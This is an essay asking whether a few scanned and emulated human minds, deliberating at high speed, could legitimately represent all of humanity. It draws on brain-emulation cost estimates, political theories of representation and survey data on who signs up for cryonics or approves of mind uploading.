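# Whether a few emulated deliberators can represent all of humanity

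## The proposal that scanned minds deliberate for everyone

A brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one, but philosophers and AI researchers discuss how emulations might be used. In one proposal, a project would scan a small number of people, run the resulting minds on fast computers, and let them work out over many subjective years what humanity should value in the long run. Everyone else would then act on the answer, or at least give it great weight. The difficulty is that a few dozen or a few hundred people would be speaking for about eight billion.

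### What an emulation is

An uploaded brain would keep its owner's memories, ideas and ways of thinking, according to Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World*. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey, adds that an emulation must produce the original's outputs by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail, whereas a simulation can produce them by any means. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The distinction matters because long deliberation consists largely of meeting arguments that are new to the person, and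 past records give an imitation the least guidance there.

Making an emulation starts with recordings of activity in living brains, which show how neurons behave. Technicians then remove the brain to be copied, fix it chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices or swell it in a gel, and photograph the whole brain finely enough to see single synapses, the junctions between neurons. Software traces the wiring, and modellers fit equations to it. The process destroys the brain, so the template, the person whose brain the project scans, gives up biological life, and the first volunteers would be an unusual, self-selected group.

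As of late 2026, no one has emulated a human or a mouse, and the largest complete wiring map is of a male fruit fly, which has about 166,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). The nearest thing to an emulated animal is the virtual fly in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). A simplified brain model steers its simulated body through a handful of behaviours, but learning and internal state are largely missing. At human scale, researchers at Fudan University in China have run 86 billion simplified neurons at about 1/120 of natural speed, but they guessed the wiring from a coarse MRI scan.

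Eon's chief executive announced the virtual fly by saying "We've uploaded a fruit fly", and others in the field objected. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the simulated body already contained controllers for walking and grooming, so a short script (if dusty, groom; if there is sugar, feed) could have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* proposes a stricter test. Part of that test is whether the program carries one individual's memories or synaptic strengths, since a program that carries neither is a generic model.

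A generic model would be useless as a panellist because it would not be a model of any particular person. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, since researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough of it. Stanford University's new "digital twin" of the human brain has a related limitation. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Such imaging cannot resolve individual neurons, so the result would be a simulation by the definition above. It would also be a single model built from many people's data, whereas the proposal needs models of distinct individuals.

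### The long reflection, and why anyone would hand it to emulations

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out its values before making irreversible decisions, such as how to settle other star systems or what kinds of minds to create. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill popularized the idea. The argument for it begins with slavery, which most societies once accepted. It took centuries of argument and struggle to turn opinion against it. People alive now probably hold some views that are just as bad without noticing. If they make an irreversible choice while holding those views, no later generation can correct the mistake, so it would be better to take as long as necessary to think first.

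Deliberation could take centuries, and everyone would have to put off the big decisions during that time. Emulations appear to avoid this long wait. A program can in principle run faster than the brain tissue it copies, so a great deal of subjective time might fit into one calendar year, and most of the world would only have to wait that year.

Emulated people also have an advantage over AI systems built from scratch. Developers have to train human values into such a system, and the training may fail. An emulation of a decent person would have that person's values from the start, because it works the way the person does. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, which opposes the research, grants that an emulation would be aligned or mostly aligned in a sense. But the same essay describes an uploaded human as very powerful and disconnected from humanity, and disconnection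 is a drawback in someone who is supposed to speak for others.

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* mentions the long reflection as a possible later use for emulations, but is sceptical that anyone needs them as a reference copy of human values. It argues that language models already contain a rich picture of what people value, and that researchers can interview living people, which, unlike scanning, doesn't kill them. This is a fair objection to scanning someone merely to find out what they care about now. It has less force against the present proposal to find out what people would come to care about after centuries of argument, which no interview can reveal.

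A second objection in the memo, which is harder to answer, is that the long reflection is the hardest case to emulate, speed up and validate. Scientists understand fairly well how neurons pass signals over milliseconds, but they know much less about how synapses change over hours and days. A mind that reflects for centuries depends on those changes throughout. The memo compares an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules to a person after long use of a drug, who is recognisable but has altered emotions, learning and personality. If such an emulation changed its mind about ethics after 300 years, it would be hard to tell whether an argument or a modelling error was the cause.

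### Why the first panel would be small

The panel is the set of emulated people who deliberate on behalf of everyone else. Cost alone would keep the first panel small, and scanning might be the largest expense.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of mapping one neuron fell from about $16,500 in the original roundworm project, published in 1986, to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The survey's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), projects a fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030 and uses $100 billion as the budget threshold for a human map. Schons scales up the expected cost of a mouse map and estimates about $100 billion for the first human brain and tens of billions for each one after it, when the microscopes are already paid for. For a map to cost $1 billion, the price would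 have to drop to about one cent per neuron.

These numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily. In the same essay, Schons also estimates that the first complete human emulation would cost only tens of billions of dollars, and allows that costs could easily be ten times higher. The memo gives a lower estimate for scanning, around $4 billion per brain with an optimised version of the gel-swelling method. But even at $10 billion for each brain after the first, scanning 100 people would cost more than $1 trillion.

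The memo estimates that running one human emulation would take about 20,000 H100-class chips (the H100 is a standard AI processor), mostly because several petabytes of synapse data must stay in memory the whole time. At ordinary rental prices, that would cost $40,000 an hour. A panel of 100 running at natural human speed would need two million such chips, about 5 per cent of the world stock that the memo forecasts for the end of 2026, and would cost some $35 billion a year.

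But according to the memo, if human values vary too much for a single emulation to be representative, the project has to scan proportionally more people, each of whom must accept the destruction of their brain. Running several emulations from one template would be cheaper. On the memo's figures, running one more copy for a year at natural speed costs about $350 million, less than a tenth of the price of scanning a new person. A project short of money would therefore be tempted to add deliberators by copying people it had already scanned instead of scanning more people.

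### A panel of one hundred

In the running example used here, a project scans 100 people from a pool of volunteers and runs one emulation of each. The 100 emulations deliberate for 1,000 subjective years during one calendar year, on behalf of about eight billion people. Each therefore represents about 80 million people, close to the population of Germany. The example assumes that every emulation is faithful to the person scanned and keeps learning as that person would have.

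The example also assumes that emulations run at a thousand times human speed, which is generous. The memo's forecast is one to five times human speed. The simulation updates its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips have to finish one step before any of them starts the next. At a thousand times human speed, each step would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, but a single message between chips and back takes about one microsecond. At five times human speed, the same deliberation would last 200 calendar years. The example still uses the higher speed because whether 100 people can represent eight billion is mostly independent of hardware speed.

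Speed does affect representation in one way, though, because the panel could consult the outside world only rarely. If it stops to ask the public a question and the reply takes a week, the panellists wait 19 subjective years. Elected politicians hear from their voters constantly, whereas these panellists would live through decades of experience between one consultation and the next.

### The argument in five premises

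The case for treating the panel's verdict as humanity's own goes like this:

1. The panel starts with humanity's values in roughly their true proportions, or else its members are fit to be trusted with them.
2. Deliberation changes the panel as it would change everyone.
3. The voting rule gives no template undue weight.
4. Someone on the panel speaks for those whom the project cannot scan.
5. So the verdict stands for humanity's, and people have reason to accept it.

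The first premise allows two kinds of representation, one based on resemblance and the other on trust. A panel that has the same makeup as the world's population represents it by resemblance, while proposals to upload philosophically able people first give up that resemblance and rely on trust.

The second premise allows the panellists to change their minds completely, but it requires that whatever changed their minds would also have changed the minds of the other eight billion people. That requirement can fail even when every argument on the panel is a good one. A hundred people who spend 1,000 years together, without bodies and without children growing up around them, might change because of how they live as well as because of what they hear.

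Copying is the main reason for the third premise. Suppose one of the 100 templates runs as 900 copies while the other 99 run once each, and every running emulation has a vote. Copies of one person then hold about 90 per cent of the votes, so even a perfectly representative starting panel would make almost no difference.

The fourth premise concerns children, future generations and the dead, none of whom can volunteer. They matter more here than in ordinary politics because the decisions are supposed to be irreversible, and most of the people who live with the results may not be born yet.

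The fifth premise combines a conclusion with a further claim, that people outside the panel ought to accept its verdict, which needs a separate argument. If the first four premises hold and the panel reaches the verdict that everyone would have reached, people outside it would have good evidence about what they would think after 1,000 years of reflection. But they would not have done the reflecting, and they might reasonably say that being told the result of an argument is different from being persuaded by it.

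Whether a panel represents humanity depends largely on which of two meanings of "representative" is intended. Input representativeness is how closely the panel's views match the population's before deliberation. Output representativeness is how closely its verdict matches what the whole population would conclude after the same deliberation. Neither guarantees the other. A panel that starts out divided just as humanity is can still reach a verdict that humanity would not have reached, and an unrepresentative panel can reach the same verdict as humanity if careful thought leads nearly everyone to one conclusion regardless of their starting views. Researchers could check input representativeness with a good survey, but they would have to infer output representativeness because the whole population never goes through the deliberation.

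## What it takes to represent another person

Political theorists have long debated what relationship two people must have for one to speak or decide for the other. A panel may therefore represent humanity on one account but not on another.

Suppose the lottery for the hundred-person panel picks a woman of 40 who grows rice on a small plot in Bihar, a state of roughly 130 million people in eastern India. She agrees to the scan, and her emulation joins the panel. At the start she believes people owe far more to their family and village than to strangers. She also opposes any plan to fill other star systems with artificial minds, because she thinks the future should belong to people who are born and have parents. After 200 subjective years, or about ten weeks in Bihar, she has changed her mind on both points and votes for the plan. No other panellist has lived a life like hers, so nobody with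 a similar background can question her, and nobody at home can remove her. It is unclear whether she still represents anyone.

### Authorisation, accountability and acting for others

Modern discussion of representation usually starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin distinguished four ways of using the word. Formalistic representation concerns how representatives get their position (authorisation) and how the people they represent can hold them to account (accountability). A descriptive representative stands for people by resembling them. A symbolic representative stands for people as an emblem, as a monarch might, which depends on whether those people accept the emblem. A substantive representative acts on people's behalf and in their interest.

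Descriptive and symbolic representation are both kinds of "standing for", which requires no action, since a map or a flag can do it. Pitkin thought political representation was mainly "acting for", and defined it as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them".

A lottery can authorise people, as it does jurors, if those who must live with the decisions have set it up or agreed to it. The farmer's own consent isn't enough, because it only allowed the project to scan her brain, and her neighbours signed nothing. If they did somehow agree to the lottery, her change of mind doesn't affect her authority. Authorisation determines who holds a position, not how well they fill it, so her appointment is as valid in year 200 as in year 1.

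Accountability is harder to arrange. In later work described in the encyclopedia, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge separates accountability as punishment from accountability as giving an account. An account can go one way, like the published opinions of the US Supreme Court, or both sides can ask and answer questions. The farmer can write down her reasons, but she would struggle to hold a conversation. If each reply takes a week of real time, she can fit only about ten exchanges into her 200 years, and will spend nearly all of that time waiting.

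Pitkin's definition is more demanding than either formal notion. A representative need not follow people's actual wishes, but those wishes must remain potentially relevant, and there should be no serious and lasting conflict between the representative and the people represented. By this standard the farmer probably no longer represents her neighbours. She might if her reasons persuaded them, but that may be hard when she has had two centuries to think about star systems and they have had ten weeks.

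### Trustees and delegates

A trustee is a representative who acts on their own judgment of what is good for the people they represent, while a delegate carries out those people's wishes. The classic defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given in November 1774, just after Bristol elected him to Parliament. Burke reported that the city's other new member favoured the "coercive authority" of instructions, meaning that voters could give their member binding orders. Burke answered that he owed voters his judgment as well as his hard work, and would betray them if he sacrificed that judgment to their opinion. He saw Parliament as the assembly of one nation with one interest, rather than a meeting of ambassadors from hostile camps.

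Burke's position makes more sense if, as Pitkin reads him, he thought interests were objective and did not depend on anyone's opinions. If the good of Bristol is a fact, like the depth of its harbour, a well-informed member of Parliament can discover it without asking the voters what they think.

The farmer has some of the qualities of a trustee of this kind, since she has had 200 years to improve her judgment and has no voters to flatter. But in the same speech Burke said that a representative should live in the "closest correspondence" with constituents and give great weight to their wishes, which the panel's speed makes nearly impossible. Burke also had to face his voters again. According to an editor's note to the speech, he caused so much discontent by going against their wishes that he could not have won in 1780. He withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, which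 he held until 1794. Bristol's voters could stop him from representing them, but they could not remove him from Parliament. The farmer's position is like that safe seat from her first day, because she owes it to the scanning project and no voters can remove her.

A follower of Burke would say the farmer still represents her village, even though she now disagrees with it, if her judgment is good and she uses it for everyone's benefit. But nobody has checked her judgment. The voters of Bristol chose Burke, while the farmer was selected by lottery, regardless of how well she thinks.

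On the delegate view, a representative who votes against her village's wishes no longer represents it. But a panel of delegates could do little that a survey could not. Perhaps the villagers could instruct her to think the matter through and report her conclusion, so that she would still be obeying them if she changed her mind. They would have to actually give that instruction, though, and giving it would not commit them to accepting her conclusion.

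### Three questions in place of two labels

The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld argued in 2009 that the contrast between trustees and delegates conflates three distinctions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. They are whether a lawmaker aims at the good of all or the good of a part, whether they rely on their own judgment or someone else's, and how responsive they are to sanctions, usually the threat of losing an election. Burke's trustee seeks the good of all, relies on his own judgment and pays little attention to sanctions. A delegate is usually pictured as the opposite in all three respects. But other combinations are possible. For example, a lawmaker could pursue the good of one district, using her own judgment, with no thought of re-election.

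Quotas would make the panel's aim less clear. Its task is to find what is good for humanity as a whole, but a farmer seated under a quota for the rural poor is there because she belongs to one group. She isn't doing the job if she argues only for smallholders, but if she never argues for them, it is hard to see why the project needed a farmer.

The project's panellists are meant to think for themselves, but after two centuries with the same 99 colleagues, a panellist's judgment may be hard to tell from the group's.

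Voters cannot sanction panellists by removing them, but the people who run the computers could pause an emulation, delete it, or stop paying for its chips. Panellists who know this have a reason to please the operators. They could be very responsive to a few dozen engineers and funders but unresponsive to the eight billion people they speak for, and simply calling them trustees would hide this difference.

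Rehfeld's questions help identify what has changed about the farmer, though they don't settle whether she still represents her village. She used to put family and village first and now aims at the good of all. She relies on her own judgment as much as she did on the first day, and she is just as free from her neighbours' sanctions. The objection that she is too unaccountable to represent them in year 200 would therefore have applied equally in year 1.

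### When resemblance matters

Many political theorists reject descriptive representation because looking like someone doesn't guarantee acting for them. Mansbridge (1999) gives it a qualified defence in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* She counts shared experience as well as visible traits. For example, a representative with a background in farming is to that degree a descriptive representative of farmers. She also distinguishes two forms. In the microcosmic form, the whole assembly is a representative sample of the population, which requires drawing members by lot or something similar. In the selective form, designers adjust an existing system, for instance by reserving seats, to bring under-represented groups closer to their share of the population.

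Mansbridge argues that resemblance between representatives and the people they represent is worth its drawbacks in four situations. Two concern a group's standing. They arise when others have long doubted the group's ability to rule, and when past discrimination has left its members with little attachment to the political system. The other two concern the quality of deliberation.

The first of these is distrust. Where one group has dominated another, members of the dominant group tend not to listen and members of the other group tend not to believe them, so people communicate far more easily with a representative who shares their background. The second is what Mansbridge calls uncrystallised interests. Some issues are so new that parties and candidates have taken no position, and voters have little to go on except whether a representative is likely to react as they would. In 1993, Carol Moseley-Braun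 was the only Black member of the US Senate. When a colleague attached an amendment renewing a design patent that featured the Confederate flag, she objected and persuaded enough senators to change their votes to defeat it. She had almost certainly never mentioned the subject in her campaign, and without her the amendment would have passed unnoticed.

Few interests are less crystallised than a rice farmer's in the settlement of other stars, and people are likely to distrust a wealthy technology project that announces what humanity should value. Both are good reasons to have someone like the farmer on the panel at the beginning. They are weaker by year 200, when she has spent only 40 of her 240 years in the village. She may still notice things that others miss, such as what happens to people when someone richer has plans for their land. But Mansbridge points out that constituents judge whether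 a representative shares their experience partly from accent, choice of words and body language, and the farmer may have lost all of these. She shares her neighbours' background but no longer thinks as they do, so her claim to be a descriptive representative now rests on her memories.

It also matters that she is alone. Mansbridge writes that a single representative is enough in theory to bring a group's perspective into a discussion, but that groups need more in practice, because members develop ideas together, give one another the confidence to state unpopular views, spread out across committees and disagree among themselves. *Contingent Yes Revisited*, Mansbridge's later return to the argument, gives the example of the Black Maternal Health Caucus in the US Congress, where new thinking depended on Black women both being present and talking to each other. With 100 seats for eight billion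 people, Bihar could expect one or two. A second farmer might have told the first that she had forgotten what village life was like. Or the second farmer might have changed her mind too, which would be some evidence that the arguments caused the change.

Another problem with treating one farmer as the voice of all farmers is what Mansbridge calls essentialism, the assumption that everyone in a group shares some essential nature. A landless labourer in the same village might have disagreed with the farmer from the start.

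### Representatives who look within

*Rethinking Representation* (Mansbridge, 2003) describes several ways in which American legislators represent people. Some keep their campaign promises, and others do what they expect voters to reward at the next election. Both approaches depend on elections, which the panel doesn't have, but two others come closer to its situation.

In gyroscopic representation, representatives act on their own principles and common sense, which come partly from their background. In 1981 Mansbridge asked several Illinois legislators how they knew what their constituents thought of the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of sexual equality. One rural member said he knew because his constituents had grown up and worked the same way he had. Her 1999 article says that a representative whose background really does match their voters' interests will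 reflect the policies those voters would choose if they had greater knowledge and more time for reflection. This is almost exactly what output representativeness means, and the panel's designers would actually give its members the extra time.

Whether the farmer is still a gyroscopic representative depends on why she changed her mind, even though she casts the same vote whatever the reason. Perhaps she started from something her neighbours also believe, such as that one must feed a stranger who comes to the door, and gradually concluded that distance doesn't cancel the duty. In that case her principles have held steady, and her neighbours might have reached the same conclusion given the time. But she might instead have stopped caring about birth and parenthood because she hasn't met a child in 200 years. Her neighbours, who meet children every day, would then have no reason to think they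 would have come to agree with her.

Gyroscopic representation also depends on someone choosing the representative. Voters can't steer the representative afterwards, so they exercise control by picking the right person. Mansbridge called this the selection model in later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It works only if the representative already has their own reasons for doing what the voters want, and even then voters keep some sanctions in reserve. A lottery doesn't select people for having such reasons, and the public has no sanctions it could use against the panel.

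The other form is surrogate representation. Mansbridge, as quoted in Lavi's *Surrogate representation in a comparative perspective*, meant a representative "with whom one has no electoral relationship" because that person sits for another district. Mickey Leland, a Black congressman from Texas, was one, and his district administrator said that he had to be the Black congressman for the entire Southwest. In a broader sense, surrogate representation is speaking for people who did not choose the representative and cannot remove them. All 100 panellists are surrogates for everyone in that broader sense. Unlike the farmer, Leland also had a district of his own, whose voters could dismiss him if he lost touch.

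Mansbridge proposes judging surrogates by how well the whole system works, especially how well it deliberates, rather than by comparing each representative with each voter. By this standard, the farmer can still represent poor farmers in Bihar, Bangladesh or Nigeria if she brings their concerns to the panel. Her change of mind matters less if someone else still argues that the future should belong to people who are born. If no one does, the many people who hold that view have lost their surrogate.

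### Representation as a claim

All these accounts assume that there is some fact about what the people represented want or need, which a representative can match or miss. In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) rejects this assumption and treats representation as a claim that somebody makes and an audience accepts or refuses. Each claim has a maker, a subject, an object, a referent and an audience. Here the maker is the scanning project, which puts forward the farmer as the subject. She stands for the object, the considered outlook of the rural poor, which is related to the referent, several hundred million actual people. The audience is the rest of the world.

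The object, a picture of a constituency, differs from the referent, the constituency itself, as a Rembrandt self-portrait differs from Rembrandt. "The considered outlook of the rural poor" is the project's picture of those people, and other pictures are possible. Saward criticises both the trustee view and the delegate view for supposing that a constituency has fixed interests that anyone can identify. That criticism fits the panel well, because before the deliberation nobody, including the villagers, knows what the villagers would want done with the stars.

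People can also answer back to claims made about them, which Saward calls "reading back" a claim. His example is the retort "who are you to tell me what I want?" Politicians hear it often. In the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration, and much of the audience did not accept this. If the farmer announces that villagers would, on reflection, welcome artificial minds, the villagers can say that they would not. On Saward's account, it remains open whether she still represents them until they have heard the claim and responded, and even if they accept it, it could still be disputed.

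He also warns that a claim to speak for people can silence them. A government that has already heard from "the rural poor" on the panel may see no need to visit Bihar. The philosopher Wendy Salkin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, points out that audiences can turn someone into an informal representative just by treating them as one. The farmer might insist after 200 years that she speaks only for herself, and governments might still quote her as the voice of rural India.

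One worry about this view is that people may accept a claim because someone has misled them, or the wrong people may be the ones who accept it. Saward's 2006 article mostly describes representation and leaves open when it is legitimate. In a later paper, *Making Representations*, he says that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. For a claim about villagers in Bihar, the appropriate constituency must surely include the villagers, so approval from governments and the project's funders would not be enough.

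### What the five premises need

The first premise of the argument for the panel allows representation by either mirroring or trusteeship. Mirroring requires a faithful sample, which means that the right people are in the pool and the draw does not distort it. Members need not be competent, since a sample that left out poor reasoners would be inaccurate. Trusteeship does not require a faithful sample, but it does require good judgment and some form of authorisation, just as skill alone does not entitle a surgeon to operate on someone who has refused.

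The farmer gets her seat because she is typical of rural Bihar. When she stops being typical, the panel's defenders cannot simply reply that she has become wise, because the project did not choose her for wisdom. The two defences can be combined only through something like gyroscopic representation, in which resemblance at the start is evidence of how a person will judge later. This works if people who begin alike also change alike when they deliberate, as the second premise asserts. That is an empirical assumption, and it does not follow from the definition of a representative sample.

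Mansbridge distinguishes an assembly's deliberative work, which is to understand the issues, from its aggregative work, which is to settle conflicts of interest fairly. For aggregation, each interest should have votes in proportion to the number of people who hold it. A panel that only exchanged arguments could tolerate some imbalance, because one good speaker may be enough to get a point across. If the panel votes, extra copies of one emulated person would be a serious defect, even if every copy argued well.

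The fourth premise requires the emulated deliberators to speak for people the project cannot scan. This is an extreme form of surrogate representation, because people who are not yet born cannot choose a surrogate or respond to one.

The last premise, that people have reason to accept the verdict, requires that they authorise the deliberators beforehand or accept the verdict afterwards. Neither resemblance nor good judgment is a substitute. Even if the farmer reached exactly the view her neighbours would hold after 200 years of thought, she would still need their agreement to settle the matter for them.

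## Who would be scanned first

Nobody yet knows who would volunteer to be scanned. The best evidence comes from three groups of people. A few thousand pay to have their brains or bodies preserved after death. A larger number say in surveys that they would like to, or might. The third group is participants in a handful of psychology studies, who say whether they approve of mind uploading, which means moving a mind from a brain into a computer. These groups are easy to confuse, but someone who approves of uploading may not want to be uploaded.

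### People who pay for preservation

Most people who pay for preservation are cryonics customers. A cryonics provider cools the body or head after legal death and stores it at a very low temperature, in the hope that future medicine can revive the person. A newer method, aldehyde fixation, uses chemicals to lock the brain's proteins in place. Brain mapping starts with the same step, so a fixed brain is closer to being ready to scan. But customers of either service may be hoping for biological revival, so their payment doesn't show that they have volunteered for emulation.

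Very few people have arranged to be cryopreserved. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) gave worldwide totals of about 400 preservations and 3,100 living people with legal and financial arrangements in place. Alcor, one of the two largest providers, reported 1,397 members at the end of 2021, and has since passed 1,500, according to Cryonics Society's *FutureNews*. At the end of 2020 it had 134 men and 47 women in storage, so 74 per cent were male. Tomorrow Biostasis, a Berlin company, had about 700 paying members in late 2024. According to Fortune (2024), its customers are typically healthy, aged 30 to 40 and working in technology, and are more likely to be men.

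Prices for brain preservation vary by a factor of nine. The figures below for Sparks Brain Preservation, a non-profit in Oregon, come from its price list, *Services*. The others come from *Nectome all that I know*, an essay by a customer who visited the start-up Nectome in March 2026.

| Provider | Service | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Cryonics Institute | Cryonics, no emergency response | $28,000 |
| Sparks | Brain, chemically fixed | $45,000 ($36,000 for long-term members) |
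| Alcor | Head, cryonics | $80,000 plus dues |
| Sparks | Whole body, chemically fixed | $100,000 ($80,000 for long-term members) |
| Alcor | Whole body, cryonics | $200,000 plus dues |
| Tomorrow Biostasis | Cryonics | about $220,000 plus dues |
| Nectome | Whole body, chemically fixed | $250,000 |

Nectome had not preserved a human client when the essay's author visited. It was offering early customers either a preservation for $100,000 or a $20,000 card that gives a discount on preservation. The discount grows each year until preservation is free after ten years. The author bought two cards. In 2018 the company's price was $10,000, and Fortune (2018) reported 25 paying customers, including Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator.

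Life insurance makes these prices easier to afford, at least for the young and healthy. The same author pays about $250 a year for a policy that pays $250,000 if the holder dies before 2042.

The fullest picture of cryonicists comes from a survey that Max Marty ran in 2022. Cryonics Society's *13 Surprising Things We’ve Learned About Cryonicists* reports that most of the 244 respondents came from online cryonics communities and that only about 55 per cent had fully signed up for cryonics. Their average age was 43. About 85 per cent were men, nearly 94 per cent lived in cities or suburbs, and computer science accounted for 31 per cent of their degrees. Libertarians were the largest political group, also at 31 per cent, followed by progressives and social democrats, and very few respondents were conservatives. Just over half were atheists. The article gives inconsistent figures for how many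 were religious, ranging from about a tenth to a quarter. Roughly a quarter had children.

A panel of 100 drawn in those proportions would have 85 men and only about 25 parents.

Marty also asked about personal identity, and *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* reports the answers. About half of respondents said that a digital copy made by destructively scanning their brain would be them in all the ways that matter. About 43 per cent said they cared as much about an uploaded version of themselves 200 years from now as about themselves today. But about 45 per cent did not believe that a non-organic system could be conscious even in principle. So even among people keen on preservation, about half might not expect to survive a scan.

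Relatives can also arrange a person's preservation. *The Brits Paying To Be Frozen After Death* (Rowlands, 2026) summarises reporting by the journalist Chantalle Edmunds, who writes about a woman named Gaspar. Gaspar calls the preservation of her mother's brain at Sparks a "triumph". Sparks has a separate set of forms for people who arrange preservation for a relative. Some of the brains it receives this way may belong to people who never chose to be scanned, let alone to speak for humanity. Decisions by relatives may also partly explain why women make up 26 per cent of Alcor's patients but no more than about 15 per cent of Marty's respondents.

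### People who say they would

In July 2020 Gillett and colleagues advertised a survey on Craigslist in 36 American metropolitan areas, offering a chance to win a $100 gift card, and analysed 1,478 responses. About 20 per cent of respondents had not signed up for cryopreservation but said they were interested. Six per cent said they intended to be cryopreserved, but 81 per cent of those had done nothing to formalise it, so about one respondent in 90 had taken any step, even telling their family. One in 90 American adults would be nearly three million people, about a thousand times the number worldwide who have made arrangements.

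Part of the gap must come from the sample. The advertisement mentioned brain freezing, which probably drew people who already had opinions about it, and the researchers belong to the European Biostasis Foundation, a cryopreservation organisation with an interest in finding demand. But part of the gap surely exists because people can tick a box without committing to anything. Forecasts of how many people would agree to a scan are likely to be far too high if they rely on stated interest alone.

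Men in this survey were more interested than women, and people with high incomes for their age were more interested than those with low ones. Both effects were weak, with correlations of about 0.12 for sex and 0.09 for income (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). *Scientific Immortality* (2022), from Theos and the Faraday Institute, describes a YouGov poll of 5,153 people in which the sex difference was clearer. In that poll, 25 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women said they would like to live forever if scientists could engineer it.

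Younger people in the YouGov poll were also keener. *Interest in biostasis*, which reports a 2021 survey, found more interest among the young, the non-religious and people in computing. But Gillett and colleagues found no significant difference by age in general attitudes, so the effect of age is less certain than that of sex.

Occupation might matter in a way that sex and age don't. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* found that users of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, were more likely to be interested in cryonics if they worked with computers and less likely if they worked in biology, neuroscience or statistics. If scanning attracts the same people, the pool will be short of those best able to judge whether an emulation has gone wrong.

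### People who approve of uploading

Some AI safety researchers worry that uploading would appeal mainly to callous and selfish people. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, tested this on 1,007 native English speakers recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants filled in a questionnaire on three "dark" personality traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (the tendency to manipulate others in a calculating way). They then judged 12 dilemmas in which someone could prevent a greater harm by killing or injuring one person. Accepting the killing or injury counted as a utilitarian judgment.

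Finally, participants read a story about a scientist who injects himself with microscopic robots. The robots replace his neurons one by one, and a computer receives a copy of his brain's workings. His body falls to the floor, and he wakes up inside the computer. The participants rated nine statements about what he had done, such as whether it was morally correct.

Approval of the scientist correlated with utilitarian judgment (0.26) and Machiavellianism (0.18). The strongest correlation was with sexual disgust (−0.32), so people who found sexual matters more disgusting tended to approve less. Before collecting the data, the team had predicted that psychopathy would be the trait that mattered. That link was weak, and it lost significance when they dropped another, non-significant link from their statistical model. In an analysis they labelled exploratory, they then replaced psychopathy with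 Machiavellianism, and the model fitted better. Because they made this change after their first prediction had failed, the result needs to be confirmed in a new sample.

The article concludes that antisocial people might take up uploading disproportionately. Its data can't establish this, because the researchers asked participants about a fictional scientist, not whether they wanted to be uploaded themselves. A Machiavellian participant might approve of the scientist because he thinks people can do what they like with their own brains, yet not want to be uploaded himself.

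If people who approve more were also more likely to volunteer, however, even weak correlations between approval and other traits could matter, because a project would be recruiting from the extreme end of the population. Suppose the volunteers were the most approving 1 per cent of people, and that approval and the other traits all follow bell curves. With a correlation of 0.18, the average volunteer would be about half a standard deviation above the mean in Machiavellianism, or more manipulative than roughly 68 per cent of people. For utilitarian judgment, the equivalent figure would be about 75 per cent. The shift in utilitarian judgment might weaken the panel's claim to represent humanity more, since the panel would have to consider when it is right to sacrifice some people's interests for the good of many.

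Religion seems to work in the opposite direction. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) compared approval with beliefs about the afterlife. On a scale from 1 to 7, approval of the scientist averaged 4.58 among people who believed that the mind ends with the body, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among believers in some form of afterlife. The difference is real but modest, and believers' average was close to the midpoint. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved slightly less. The study used the same 1,007 respondents as the one on Machiavellianism, so the two don't provide independent confirmation of each other, and its analyses were also exploratory.

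An earlier study from the same line of research, from 2018, found that people with more exposure to science fiction were more likely to approve of uploading. Religious people approved less in an American sample but not in a Finnish one, which suggests that the effect of religion depends on the country.

The 2018 study also found more approval of uploading among people who were anxious about death. Gillett and colleagues found no link between fear of death and interest in cryopreservation. They had expected people who didn't believe in an afterlife to be more interested, but found no significant effect. The comparison is loose because cryonics isn't uploading. But if fear of death can predict approval without predicting interest, the same could be true of Machiavellianism.

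### How the first templates would be an unusual group

Life insurance can cover $45,000 for cryonics, but not a scan that costs billions of dollars. Only a billionaire, a large company or a government could buy one. Some very rich people have already signed up for cryonics, including Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Martine Rothblatt, the founder of United Therapeutics, according to Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* (2026). Fight Aging!'s *A Reinvigorated Alcor and Growth in Cryonics* reports that the Rothblatt family's recent gift was one of the largest Alcor has received from an individual donor. Someone who paid for an entire scanning project could expect a say in who went first.

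In the running example, the project pays for the scans, so volunteers wouldn't need to be rich. But a project that struggled to find volunteers might use brains already in storage, because scanning them wouldn't kill anyone. Its templates would then mostly be men who could afford preservation decades earlier.

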